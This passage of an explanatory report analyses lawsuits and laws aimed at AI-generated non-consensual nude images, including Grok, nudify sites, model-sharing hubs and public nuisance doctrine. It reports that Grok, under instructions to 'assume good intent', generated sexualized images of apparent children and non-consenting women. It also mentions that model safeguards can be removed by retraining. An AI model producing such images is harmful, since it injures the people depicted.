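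A fake nude of a classmate belongs in the second category, and federal appeals courts have generally upheld convictions for such pictures, though not all for the same reason. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, declined to treat a picture combining a real girl's face with an adult's body as wholly unprotected, but it upheld the conviction because the government's interest in protecting the girl was strong enough. A state relying on the estimated 23,000 Grok pictures of apparent children would have to show either that they depicted real children or that they were obscene.

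Obscenity is the main exception to First Amendment protection that covers images of adults. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A picture of a woman in a bikini is very unlikely to meet that test, even if Grok made it without her consent. Many of the best-documented Grok pictures are therefore among the hardest for a government to suppress as obscenity.

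The law on altered pictures of adults is less settled. A realistic fake can defame someone by making viewers believe that she posed for it. Courts have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld one under strict scrutiny, the most demanding free speech test, which requires a law to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. A fake picture reveals no private fact, so the comparison is imperfect, but the humiliation and lack of consent are much the same.

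The most direct test so far involves a Minnesota statute that bans nudification tools. The statute passed 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). It applies when a tool takes a picture of an identifiable person and adds an intimate body part not in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would think it was that person's. A company can owe $500,000 per violation, 200 times Virginia's maximum.

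xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nudes of others without consent. Its objection was that the law "punishes AI platforms for assisting in the creation" of a great deal of lawful speech, according to MPR News (2026). It gave satirical pictures of President Trump and Musk in scant clothing as examples. The point has some force because Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast, and xAI says that the ban also covers pictures of people who have consented. Mike Masnick, a free speech writer who says he understands why people dislike both Musk and nudify apps, also thinks the law is too broad (Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) sets out his view).

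Ellison's office replied that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anybody says. This is the weaker of its two arguments, because nobody can tell whether a tool breaks the law without looking at what its pictures show. Its stronger argument is that xAI asked the court to block the whole law, so the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. xAI will struggle to show that satire is a large enough share of what people do with nudification tools.

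No judge has yet ruled on that. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal appeals court then put the law on hold while the dispute continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

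A public nuisance order could be easier to defend than Minnesota's statute. A judge would issue it against one company after hearing evidence that its tool had caused harm, and could write in exceptions for consent and satire. But the simplest order, requiring the company to refuse every sexual edit of a real person, would have the same weakness as the Minnesota ban, so an exception for verified adults editing their own pictures would also help protect the order on appeal.

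### xAI's case against its users

SpaceXSI says that the users are the wrongdoers. After Virginia and Oregon sued, it said that sexual content involving minors, "whether real or AI-generated, is abhorrent", and that neither this content nor explicit pictures of people who had not consented belonged on its services. It called attempts to make such material "a serious crime" and said that those responsible should be prosecuted. It also said that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", and it has brought at least three federal suits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). In January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok.

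The users did wrong, and some of them broke the law, but a court can hold both a user and xAI responsible for the same picture. Virginia argues that xAI made the abuse easy. It points to published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. If Virginia proves this, xAI will find it hard to blame users for defeating its safeguards, because Grok had few safeguards against some requests.

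xAI also has more control over users than its lawyers' arguments suggest. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors that it might not have "insight into, or control over" how third parties used its AI. That is true of a downloadable model but not of a hosted one like Grok. By the time Judge Frank considered Minnesota's law, xAI had already changed Grok's image tools for people in that state, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A company that can do this for one state can do it for the others, which also makes it harder to claim that it could not obey an injunction.

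Lawsuits against individual users can't reach many of them. More than half of victims do not know who made the pictures, according to testimony quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The company may be able to identify the user from its records, but the victim usually has to go to court to see them.

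## Downloadable models, anonymous sites and copied images

xAI could change Grok for users in Minnesota because Grok runs on computers that xAI controls. The company has no such power over somebody who runs a different model at home or pays an anonymous website. It also cannot reach pictures that people have saved. Even a state that won every order it asked for against xAI would still have to deal with these.

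### Models that anyone can copy

People who download an image model can adapt it to depict a particular person and then share the altered version, called a variant. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted every variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people exchange image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times.

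They also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of downloadable models. These came from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of all kinds. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

These are counts of tools, and nobody knows how many pictures each download produced. Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy", and gave far fewer a more explicit tag. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave such tags off. People could be using a small share of the variants for abuse imagery, or most of them. "Celebrity" is also a loose term, since one variant depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

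In states that require control, a claim against the developer of a downloadable model would probably fail, as the claims against the paint makers did. Where the claim can proceed, a court could order the developer to stop offering the files on its own pages. That would matter because people keep downloading new copies. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face had about five million downloads a month between them when Hawkins and colleagues wrote. The court could also order the developer to help pay for removing images, or to act against businesses that build nudify services on the model in breach of any license terms forbidding abuse.

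An order about future models would probably do more. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the new Flux variants that the researchers examined on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Users evidently switch to better models quickly, so old files should become less attractive with time. A court could require the developer to test each new model and hold it back if it readily made sexual images of real people. However, anyone with a model's files can retrain it to undo its safeguards, so the order would make abuse harder without preventing it.

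Sites that host variants can delete them, but the original developer cannot. Civitai seems to have done this well for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and the site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for CSAM. Its rules on adults were weaker because they barred sexual pictures of real people from the site but did not clearly bar models that could make them.

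Civitai later banned all models depicting real people. About 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That is roughly one in seven of those counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The rest may be circulating privately, but a casual user would now find them harder to get. Hugging Face also prohibits models for making sexual images of people without their consent, though it relies heavily on users to report them.

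Banning individual uploaders could help too. Half of the 2,804 people who had posted "Celebrity" variants had posted only one. The other half had posted 96% of the total, and one of them had posted 975.

Section 230 is the main obstacle to suing a host, because the host's users make and upload the variants. A state would have to show that the host helped develop them. Civitai let users tip uploaders, but the tips for these variants came to only about $1,500, which is weak evidence that the site was paying for abuse.

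### San Francisco's suit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. His office found that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue over business practices that break other laws, so Chiu did not have to show a public right. He asked for civil penalties, the removal of the websites and an order barring the operators from the business.

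One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. A judge approved the deal on 30 May 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office. Another defendant, Richard Tang, has settled.

Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu in February for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By then the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and was still trying to serve a ninth. It expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant does not respond, against at least three companies, two of them Estonian. Eleven of the sites had shut down, "at least in California".

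An operator can block visitors from California and continue to serve everyone else. A default judgment against an Estonian company may also bring in little money, but it is useful because the city can show it to other businesses the operator depends on. Some domain registrars, the companies that rent out web addresses, had already helped the city take sites down. Registrars can cut off an address without the operator's cooperation, even if nobody knows who the operator is.

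Prosecutors have seized the web addresses of sites that publish fake pornography. In September 2026 New York prosecutors seized 12 under a court order, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The sites had shown about 1,200 people without their consent. The U.S. Justice Department had seized similar sites in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing an address takes a site offline at once, but the files stay on the operator's server, and the operator can rent another address.

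### Whether users moved elsewhere

Researchers have measured the traffic to nudify services several times since 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harms, made the broadest count and cited an earlier one by Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tracks a smaller group of sites.

| Period | What was counted | Traffic |
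|---|---|---|
| One month of 2023 (Graphika) | 34 services | 24 million unique visitors |
| January to June 2024 (San Francisco) | The sites in its lawsuit | More than 200 million visits, or about 33 million a month |
| October 2025 (Indicator) | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 (ISD) | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |

These figures cannot show a trend because each group counted different sites. Indicator's number is two-thirds lower than San Francisco's, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's (ISD's) is two-thirds higher than Graphika's. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) included general face-swapping and image-editing sites with poor safeguards. Its ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, five times the total for Indicator's ten, and its broader list probably explains much of the difference.

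Comparisons of the same sites over time are more useful. Indicator found that traffic to the ten sites it tracked rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, a period that began shortly before San Francisco announced that ten sites had gone offline. Visits to one well-known service more than doubled from their average for the previous winter and spring. The shutdowns therefore did not noticeably reduce demand for the surviving services, and some customers of the closed sites may have moved to them.

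Revenue is harder to measure. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reported in July 2025 that nudify sites were still making millions, and that the industry had adapted as some sites closed. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a much larger figure from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from such apps. But that total includes Grok, which people also pay to use for many other things, so it is a poor estimate of what nudify services earn.

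The forum MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Its closure provides the most careful test of whether abuse moves. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each one, the study predicted what would have happened without the closure and the House vote, using a combination of other pornographic sections whose earlier activity had matched that of the deepfake section.

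On one forum, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than predicted and 111 more new contributors. On another, users made 103 more posts a week labelled as AI-generated than predicted, while posts labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, a section for sexual requests received about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as wives, coworkers and classmates.

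The study shows convincingly that abuse on these forums did not fall, but it is weaker evidence that the closure drove people to them, because it did not follow individual users. On the first forum the rise began in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its numbers harder to interpret. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, and ordinary pornographic sections would not reflect that.

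Migration from MrDeepfakes probably does not account for all of the 737 extra posts a week on one other forum, because MrDeepfakes had averaged fewer than 200 posts a week over its lifetime. More likely, some users moved while overall activity was growing. Closing one site might still help the people depicted on it, but a court could not count on that to reduce overall activity.

### Payment firms, app stores and search engines

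An injunction normally binds only the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant violate it. To reach the companies that bring customers to a nudify service, a government must usually sue them, persuade them or rely on a statute.

ISD found that about 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, from people who typed the address or had saved it. Another 25% came from search results, 16% from links on other websites, nearly 4% from social media and just under 3% from display advertisements. If search engines stopped listing these sites and half of the people who find them that way gave up, traffic would fall by about an eighth. The effect would probably be larger just after a shutdown, when customers have to look for a replacement. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to such tools within the first 20 results.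 But Section 230 would probably protect a search engine that only lists other people's sites.

Social media accounted for a small share of traffic to those ten sites, but that share still amounted to 5.8 million visits in three months, including 1.8 million from YouTube. Meta, which says it acts against promotion of nudify apps, ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools in the weeks after 10 September 2025, according to Indicator. An order could reach Meta much more easily than it could reach an anonymous operator.

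Payments to these sites are hard to cut off. ISD found signs of PayPal, Stripe or Square on dozens of the 181 sites but did not check whether the sites could take payments that way. When it followed the payments on 28 sites, it found that card payments often passed through cryptocurrency companies. There is no evidence that the mainstream payment firms knew. An order requiring those firms to drop nudify services would miss many of these payments, so a government would also have to identify and sue the intermediaries that turn card payments into cryptocurrency.

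App stores have more control, because they review each app and can remove it. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that searches in Apple's and Google's stores still led to apps that could undress people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). ISD had found the same in March, but by June its search terms no longer brought up such apps. In July Chiu's office sent both companies letters demanding action on 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The letters relied on a California law covering companies that knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of sexual deepfakes. Apple replied that it had removed three apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch report.

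The apps remained available. Sherman, who campaigns on the issue for the women's rights group UltraViolet, wrote in December that a Wired investigation had found more than 400 apps that could be used for deepfakes. Many look like ordinary photo tools, so they are harder to find by name. A better order would require the stores to test what photo-editing apps do, as an auditor would test an image generator.

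### Copies that people keep

ISD found in late March 2026 that sexualized pictures Grok had made in December were still public on X. The company that ran both Grok and X had every practical means of finding the pictures, and a court could order it to find and delete them.

On other companies' networks, the victim usually has to find and report each copy herself, unless the picture's digital fingerprint is on a shared list that participating platforms can use to block new uploads.

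Matching works only where a company can compare a file with the list, so it misses pictures stored on phones or sent in encrypted chats. Suppose ten classmates save a fake nude. If one of them later posts it on a participating network, the network can block it within seconds, but the other nine copies remain, and any of them could end up on a site that ignores removal requests.

A judge can order a known offender to delete copies but cannot check every phone in a school, and police generally need a warrant to search one. Chiu told Mantzarlis, "You can't unring the bell." His deputy, Yvonne Meré, said the pictures carry no marks linking them to the website that made them. A victim may therefore not know which service to sue, let alone who holds the copies.

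### Laws that bind the whole industry

The Take It Down Act requires every website, app or online service that provides a forum for its users' material to remove a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this on 19 May 2026, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A platform that breaks the rule can owe $53,088 per violation.

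The 48-hour deadline is a modest change for platforms that already cooperate, because it is only about 14 hours shorter than the average removal time NCMEC reports. The act should have larger effects on adults, who previously had no general federal right to removal, and on platforms that used to ignore requests. If a platform does not act within 48 hours, victims can complain to the FTC through a special website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). But victims still have to find each picture themselves, and the act does not cover email or files on someone's own device.

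By 20 May the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. Its letter to nudify services said they had no process for people to request removal, but added that this was not a formal finding. A service that only returns a picture to the customer who ordered it could argue that it provides no forum. Even if it complied, the customer would already have the file. The removal duty suits social networks much better than the services that make the images.

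Minnesota's law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to let a user "access, download or use" it to nudify a picture, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. It also bans advertising such tools. The Minnesota House Research Department says the $500,000 maximum penalty applies to each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times her losses. Briver's whole settlement in San Francisco was a fifth of the Minnesota maximum for a single use.

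The word "download" could cover sites that host model variants made for nudifying. But the law treats tools differently if they depend on the user's own technical skill, and the developer of a general downloadable model would probably rely on that distinction. A host would also invoke Section 230, which overrides conflicting state law. Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright, while Texas and California have passed laws aimed at operators, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Because a federal appeals court has put Minnesota's law on hold, nobody yet knows how well it would work against anyone except xAI.

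Britain's experience suggests that anonymous operators will ignore such laws unless somebody enforces them. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography to people in Britain have had to check users' ages properly. ISD found 163 nudify sites that appeared to be accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026. Two had real age checks, 61 had only a button for visitors to confirm they were adults, and the other 100 had neither.

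## Whether these lawsuits turn courts into regulators

A judge who tells an AI company which images its model must refuse to make, sets a maximum failure rate and appoints an auditor is doing much of a regulator's job. Legislatures normally decide whether a regulator should exist and what it may do. Opponents of public nuisance suits over products say attorneys general and judges have skipped that step, and they call the result regulation by litigation.

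Business groups have argued for years that these lawsuits turn courts into regulators. The Manhattan Institute's *Regulation By Litigation* records a conference that this conservative research group sponsored with the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. The Institute for Legal Reform says that activists and plaintiffs' lawyers have tried to make public nuisance "effectively boundless". In the Ohio opioid case, the Chamber, the American Tort Reform Association and the Product Liability Advisory Council all filed briefs for the pharmacies. Associations with their own interests, representing Ohio's counties, mayors and police officers, filed briefs for the counties, which stood to receive the money. Law professors make the most careful arguments on each side.

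### Rules that nobody could look up

Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School starts from the idea that people should be able to find out in advance what the government will punish. In *The New Public Nuisance*, Merrill (2023) argues that defining public nuisance as an "unreasonable interference" with a public right gives them no such warning, and he calls the definition a "Rorschach blot". A lawyer reading it could not confidently tell a store selling sugary drinks that make children fat, or a company whose water bottles end up in the sea, that it was safe from liability.

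Judges also apply the standard after the event, when the danger is obvious. It is now well known that OxyContin's slow-release design did not make it less addictive, but Merrill points out that this was not clear to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it reviewed the drug.

He traces the problem to an argument inside the American Law Institute. William Prosser, who was drafting the *Restatement (Second)*, defined public nuisance as a "criminal interference" with a public right. When some members called this too narrow, Prosser produced extensive research to show that nobody could sue over a public nuisance unless the law treated the conduct as a crime. The members still rejected his definition, and he resigned. His successor changed "criminal" to "unreasonable". According to the published comments, a court acts "without an established and recognized standard" when the conduct falls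 outside the traditional categories and no statute forbids it.

Leslie Kendrick of the University of Virginia thinks the duty is more familiar than Merrill suggests. A driver whose truck breaks down has done nothing wrong, but he still has to warn other drivers. In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*, Kendrick argues that nuisance law applies the same principle to public risks and requires anyone who creates one to take reasonable steps to reduce it. Merrill replies that all drivers know they should put out a warning, and that courts recognized that duty long ago. Nobody has settled what the seller of a lawful product owes to society at large.

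This disagreement is about how widely people already accept a duty, and by that measure AI-generated abuse imagery is much closer to the broken-down truck than to bottled water. No company needs a court to tell it not to make sexual pictures of a real child. But in December 2025 a company could not have looked up how many requests for such pictures its filter could miss before the law held it responsible. An order about future conduct largely solves this problem, because the company learns the standard before it faces a penalty. The objection has more force against an abatement fund, which charges a company for the continuing effects of what it did before anyone had set the standard.

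### A way around product liability

In *The Law of Public Nuisance* (2006), Victor Schwartz and Phil Goldberg compare the public nuisance claim to the Woody Allen character Zelig, whose personality changes to suit his surroundings. Both are lawyers who have represented business groups, including the Product Liability Advisory Council in the Ohio case. Their side's main complaint is that governments use public nuisance to escape the limits of product liability law. *Game Over* (2010) lists three defenses that governments try to avoid: that the product was not the defendant's, that it did not cause the harm, and that the plaintiff sued too late.

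Goldberg (2025), in *Ohio Joins the Growing List of States to Reject the Public Nuisance*, calls the result a "super tort". He notes that governments now use it against car makers over stolen cars and against energy companies over climate change. He writes as special counsel to the Manufacturers' Accountability Project. The American Tort Reform Association's *Public nuisance laws have no place in product liability determinations* makes the same case to newspaper readers.

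Courts have often supported this complaint with history. Rhode Island's Supreme Court said in 2008 that nobody had ever applied public nuisance law to products. Kendrick shows that this is wrong. In the 1660s an English legal writer named Sheppard listed common nuisances, including butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit for people to consume. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century list included making and selling fireworks. Blackstone also wrote that a trade that harms one neighbor can also be a public nuisance if it harms the public.

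Kendrick's evidence disproves the claim that products never counted as public nuisances, but it gives less support to the modern suits. Sheppard's apothecary sold bad medicine to his own customers, while a company that made lead pigment in 1940 sold it through others to people it never met. By this comparison, a nudify service that sells a fake nude directly to the customer who ordered it looks more like a traditional nuisance than most of the products that governments have sued over.

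Kendrick also argues that product liability suits leave some harms uncompensated. A family that sues over an overdose death recovers nothing for the crowded hospital or the overworked ambulance crew. Most private suits against tobacco and opioid companies failed anyway, partly because the companies blamed the victims. Purdue stressed the personal failings of people who became addicted, and some states refuse compensation for injuries that result from the victim's own crime.

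That part of her argument is weaker for AI-generated abuse imagery, because a company cannot blame the woman in the picture. Private suits could therefore do more for these victims than they did for opioid victims. A government suit would still be the better way to fund a removal team, which no single victim would pay for.

### Attorneys general as lawmakers

Donald Gifford, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues in *Suing the Tobacco and Lead Pigment Industries* that these suits move the power to regulate products from the legislature to the attorney general. That shift is his main concern, but he also doubts that the remedy would work even if the government won. The slow progress of California's lead paint program gives that doubt some support.

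The Ohio Supreme Court took a similar view of its role. Deters acknowledged that opioids had damaged every part of the state but said the court "must yield to the branch of government with the constitutional authority" to weigh policy and design a remedy. Oklahoma's highest court also said it was leaving policy to the elected branches when it ruled for Johnson & Johnson.

The practical reason, according to Merrill, is that judges hear from the parties in front of them, whereas legislators can hold hearings, agencies can invite public comments, and both can compromise among many interests. In the opioid settlement, for example, governments and companies agreed on the limits for pharmacies, and patients who needed buprenorphine were not parties.

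One reply is that most attorneys general answer to voters. Forty-three states elect theirs by popular vote, according to *Potential for State Attorneys General to Promote the Public's Health*. Governors appoint them in five others, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the Supreme Court does so in Tennessee. Attorneys general also have to deal with lawmakers. The New Mexico Department of Justice, for example, briefed the state's legislators on its legal strategy against Meta.

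Elections are a weak check on any one lawsuit because voters choose an attorney general for many reasons. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* finds that attorneys general are fairly polarized. But party loyalty did not shape the opioid cases, since all fifty states sued. Kendrick takes that as a sign of how serious the problem was, while Merrill suspects that no attorney general wanted to miss the money. People in other states cannot vote for the attorney general who sues. Kendrick concedes that when a state wins money from a national company, customers everywhere may share the cost, although only that state's residents chose to sue.

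She also concedes that officials may neglect a problem because they can sue over it later. In 2021 a New York jury found an opioid maker liable but assigned 10% of the responsibility to the state, which was supposed to monitor excessive prescriptions.

A stronger reply is that legislatures can overrule the courts, as Ohio's did after the 2002 ruling on gun makers. But 17 years passed between its amendment on public nuisance and the ruling that the amendment ended the opioid claims. A company that expects to wait that long to win such an argument may well settle first. A legislature's silence is also hard to interpret, since legislators may approve of a ruling or may be unable to agree on a response.

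The best argument for the suits is that regulators sometimes fail badly. Kendrick quotes Nora Freeman Engstrom and Robert Rabin's summary of the opioid failures. The FDA let Purdue claim without evidence that OxyContin's design was believed to reduce its appeal to drug abusers, then approved 27 new opioids between 2009 and 2015. The Drug Enforcement Administration allowed a dramatic increase in oxycodone production from 2003 to 2013 as deaths rose. In 2007 political appointees overruled career prosecutors who apparently wanted to charge Purdue executives with felonies.

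Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Purdue admitted in 2020 that it had misled the drug agency for at least ten years about its efforts to prevent abuse. Kendrick cites Engstrom and Rabin among those who argue that suits by attorneys general began to reduce the companies' advantage over individual plaintiffs, and that public health litigation can hasten new rules. *Reforming Public Interest Tort Law to Redress Public Health Epidemics* (Rustad and Koenig, 2011) likewise defends nuisance suits as a second-best response when legislatures and agencies fail. Kendrick herself says public nuisance would rarely be the best solution to a crisis.

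Merrill argues that opioids did not need a second-best solution, because there was no political deadlock and regulators were already correcting their mistakes. That argument fits AI-generated abuse imagery better than it fits opioids. Congress passed the Take It Down Act before the Grok episode, and Minnesota banned nudification tools within months of it, although that ban is on hold. Legislators have so far moved faster than the courts, none of which has decided whether the pictures are a public nuisance. The remaining gap is narrower than the one in opioids. Nobody has set a national standard for how well an image generator must block abuse imagery, and no agency tests whether generators block it.

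### Hidden taxes and lawyers who take a share

The 1998 tobacco settlement raised cigarette prices without any legislature voting for a tax. The Cato Institute's *Restraining State Attorneys General, Curbing Government Lawsuit Abuse* argues that the attorneys general had taken over tax policy, which belongs to legislatures. The economist W. Kip Viscusi has criticized the settlement on similar grounds. Merrill extends the argument to climate suits, saying damages against oil companies would work like a huge tax on gasoline and heating.

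The description suits tobacco because each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells. Most abatement awards are fixed sums. Meta owes New Mexico $567 million whether it gains or loses users, and a fixed debt for past conduct gives a company little reason to raise its prices, since it was presumably already charging whatever earned it the most. Only the expectation of further suits works like a tax on new sales. Merrill fears that this could drive companies to stop selling opioids that patients need. An AI company might similarly withdraw photo editing in a state that sued it, but its users would lose much less than those patients would.

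Legislatures also normally decide how to spend a tax, whereas the tobacco settlement left governments free to spend the money as they liked. Between 2000 and 2005, states allocated 22.9% of the money to budget shortfalls, according to federal auditors whom Kendrick cites. One county executive's office got $145,000 worth of new furniture. These examples are a good argument for restricting what governments may buy, as the opioid settlements and abatement orders do, but a weaker argument against suing.

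Governments often hire private law firms for these cases and pay them a share of any winnings. Merrill argues that this arrangement encourages governments to sue for money rather than for orders that change behavior, and to sue the richest defendants rather than the worst ones. Doctors who sold opioid prescriptions to anyone who asked did enormous harm, but few had enough money to be worth suing. He adds that the same lawyers contribute heavily to the election campaigns of attorneys general.

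Kendrick replies that private firms let a small public office bring a case it could not otherwise afford, and bear the loss if the case fails, as most nuisance suits do. Courts also review the contracts. In the lead paint case, a Rhode Island judge rejected a contract that gave private lawyers total authority over whom to sue. California's Supreme Court barred these contracts in nuisance cases in 1985, then generally allowed them in 2010 if government lawyers stay in charge.

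In the $26 billion settlement with Johnson & Johnson and the distributors, fees and costs came to $2.3 billion, just under 9%. At that rate, lawyers would get about $1.8 million from the illustrative $20 million fund for teenagers in AI-generated images, which may not cover years of litigation against a large company. A firm working for a share of the recovery would have more reason to pursue consumer law penalties, which can run into billions but don't necessarily help anyone in the images. A government that mainly wanted safeguards and image removal might have to use its own lawyers. Public offices will sometimes pursue defendants who can't pay much, as San Francisco did when it sued nudify operators, one of whom agreed to pay $100,000.

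### Four questions to ask of any rule

In an earlier paper, *Public Nuisance as Risk Regulation*, Merrill himself wrote that a central function of public nuisance was to control risks that had not yet hurt anyone. Ordinary lawsuits had to wait for an injury, he explains, so nuisance law filled a gap. Courts have therefore done some regulating for as long as the claim has existed, and a particular order is better judged by who sets its standard, whom it binds, who checks compliance and who can revise it.

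| Question | Distributors' opioid terms | New Mexico's order against Meta | Removal duty in the Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | State attorneys general and the companies | One judge, largely using Meta's proposals | Congress |
| Whom does it bind? | Three companies | Meta, for New Mexico users | Every service that provides a forum for users' material |
| Who checks? | An outside monitor for the first five years | The state and the judge, using Meta's reports | The Federal Trade Commission |
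| Who can revise it? | The states and companies | The judge or a higher court | Congress |

The opioid terms look worst when judged by who set the standard. The companies agreed to the limits, so they can hardly complain that a judge imposed them, but the patients and pharmacists who had to live with those limits did not agree to them. In New Mexico, by contrast, Judge Biedscheid heard weeks of evidence in public and gave reasons for his choices.

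Parts of his order give the state powers like those of an agency. Meta needs state approval for its safety screens and for an education campaign that it pays for. But he let university oversight boards decide who gets access to research data, so neither Meta nor the state chooses the researchers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, observes that many of the order's terms are more rigid than the duties in the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before Congress. That partly answers Merrill, because although the standard for liability was vague, the order is in places clearer than the proposed legislation.

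The clearest limit of a lawsuit is whom it binds. Biedscheid wrote that the solutions to age verification "lie in the executive and legislative branches and not with this Court", and noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had all acted through their parliaments. He also left industry-wide features such as infinite scroll to the political branches. Critics can quote this as an admission that a court is the wrong place for such problems. Defenders can say that he recognized the boundary and stopped there, which critics say judges will not do. The defenders have the better reading of his conduct, but his restraint left in place features that he had found harmful.

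Attorney General Torrez disagreed with Biedscheid's reading of federal privacy law but agreed that the next steps lay outside the courts. He said his office would present a bill to New Mexico's legislature within weeks, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). This is a small example of a lawsuit prompting legislation, as Engstrom and Rabin would expect, though a proposed bill may not become law. Until legislatures act, companies may face different rules in different places. In Nevada, the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* granted part of the state's request for a preliminary injunction over Meta's Messenger service.

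Courts have no inspectors. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, an advocate told PBS that somebody official would now be "checking the homework" of the companies, but Meta writes the reports, which the state can ask its education department or outside experts to review. The opioid monitor comes closer to an inspection. A federal agency enforces the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, but that duty depends on victims' complaints. A court order on AI-generated abuse imagery that required an independent auditor would provide more checking than Congress has.

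Courts can have an advantage over legislatures in regulating a technology that changes within months, because a judge can amend an order after one hearing. Meta may not weaken the protections in the order before its term ends without the state's written agreement or the judge's permission. If a protection turned out to harm teenagers, either side could ask Biedscheid to change it. Statutes can go unchanged for much longer. Torrez complains that Section 230 and the children's privacy law are out of date, and that his state has not updated its consumer protection act since 1970.

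That advantage depends on someone in the case asking for the change. Pharmacy regulators who thought the opioid limits were hurting patients could only recommend that the attorneys general reconsider them. A judge about to approve terms for an image generator could reduce this problem by first publishing them and hearing from victims, performers and advertisers. The terms could also let these people ask for changes later. This would give the court something like the public comment process that Merrill thinks courts lack.

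### When the conduct is already a crime

Merrill says that his objection about vague standards would disappear if a legislature declared the conduct a public nuisance, but that no reasonable legislature would do that for cigarettes, fossil fuels or opioids. By contrast, legislatures have already condemned much AI-generated abuse imagery. CSAM is a crime everywhere in the United States, and Minnesota's legislators voted almost unanimously to ban nudification tools. Prosser's stricter definition of public nuisance, which required a crime, would also cover the worst of these images.

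A judge in such a case does not have to decide whether the pictures are harmful enough to forbid. Biedscheid took a similar shortcut when he treated the jury's finding that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law as evidence that the company's conduct was unreasonable.

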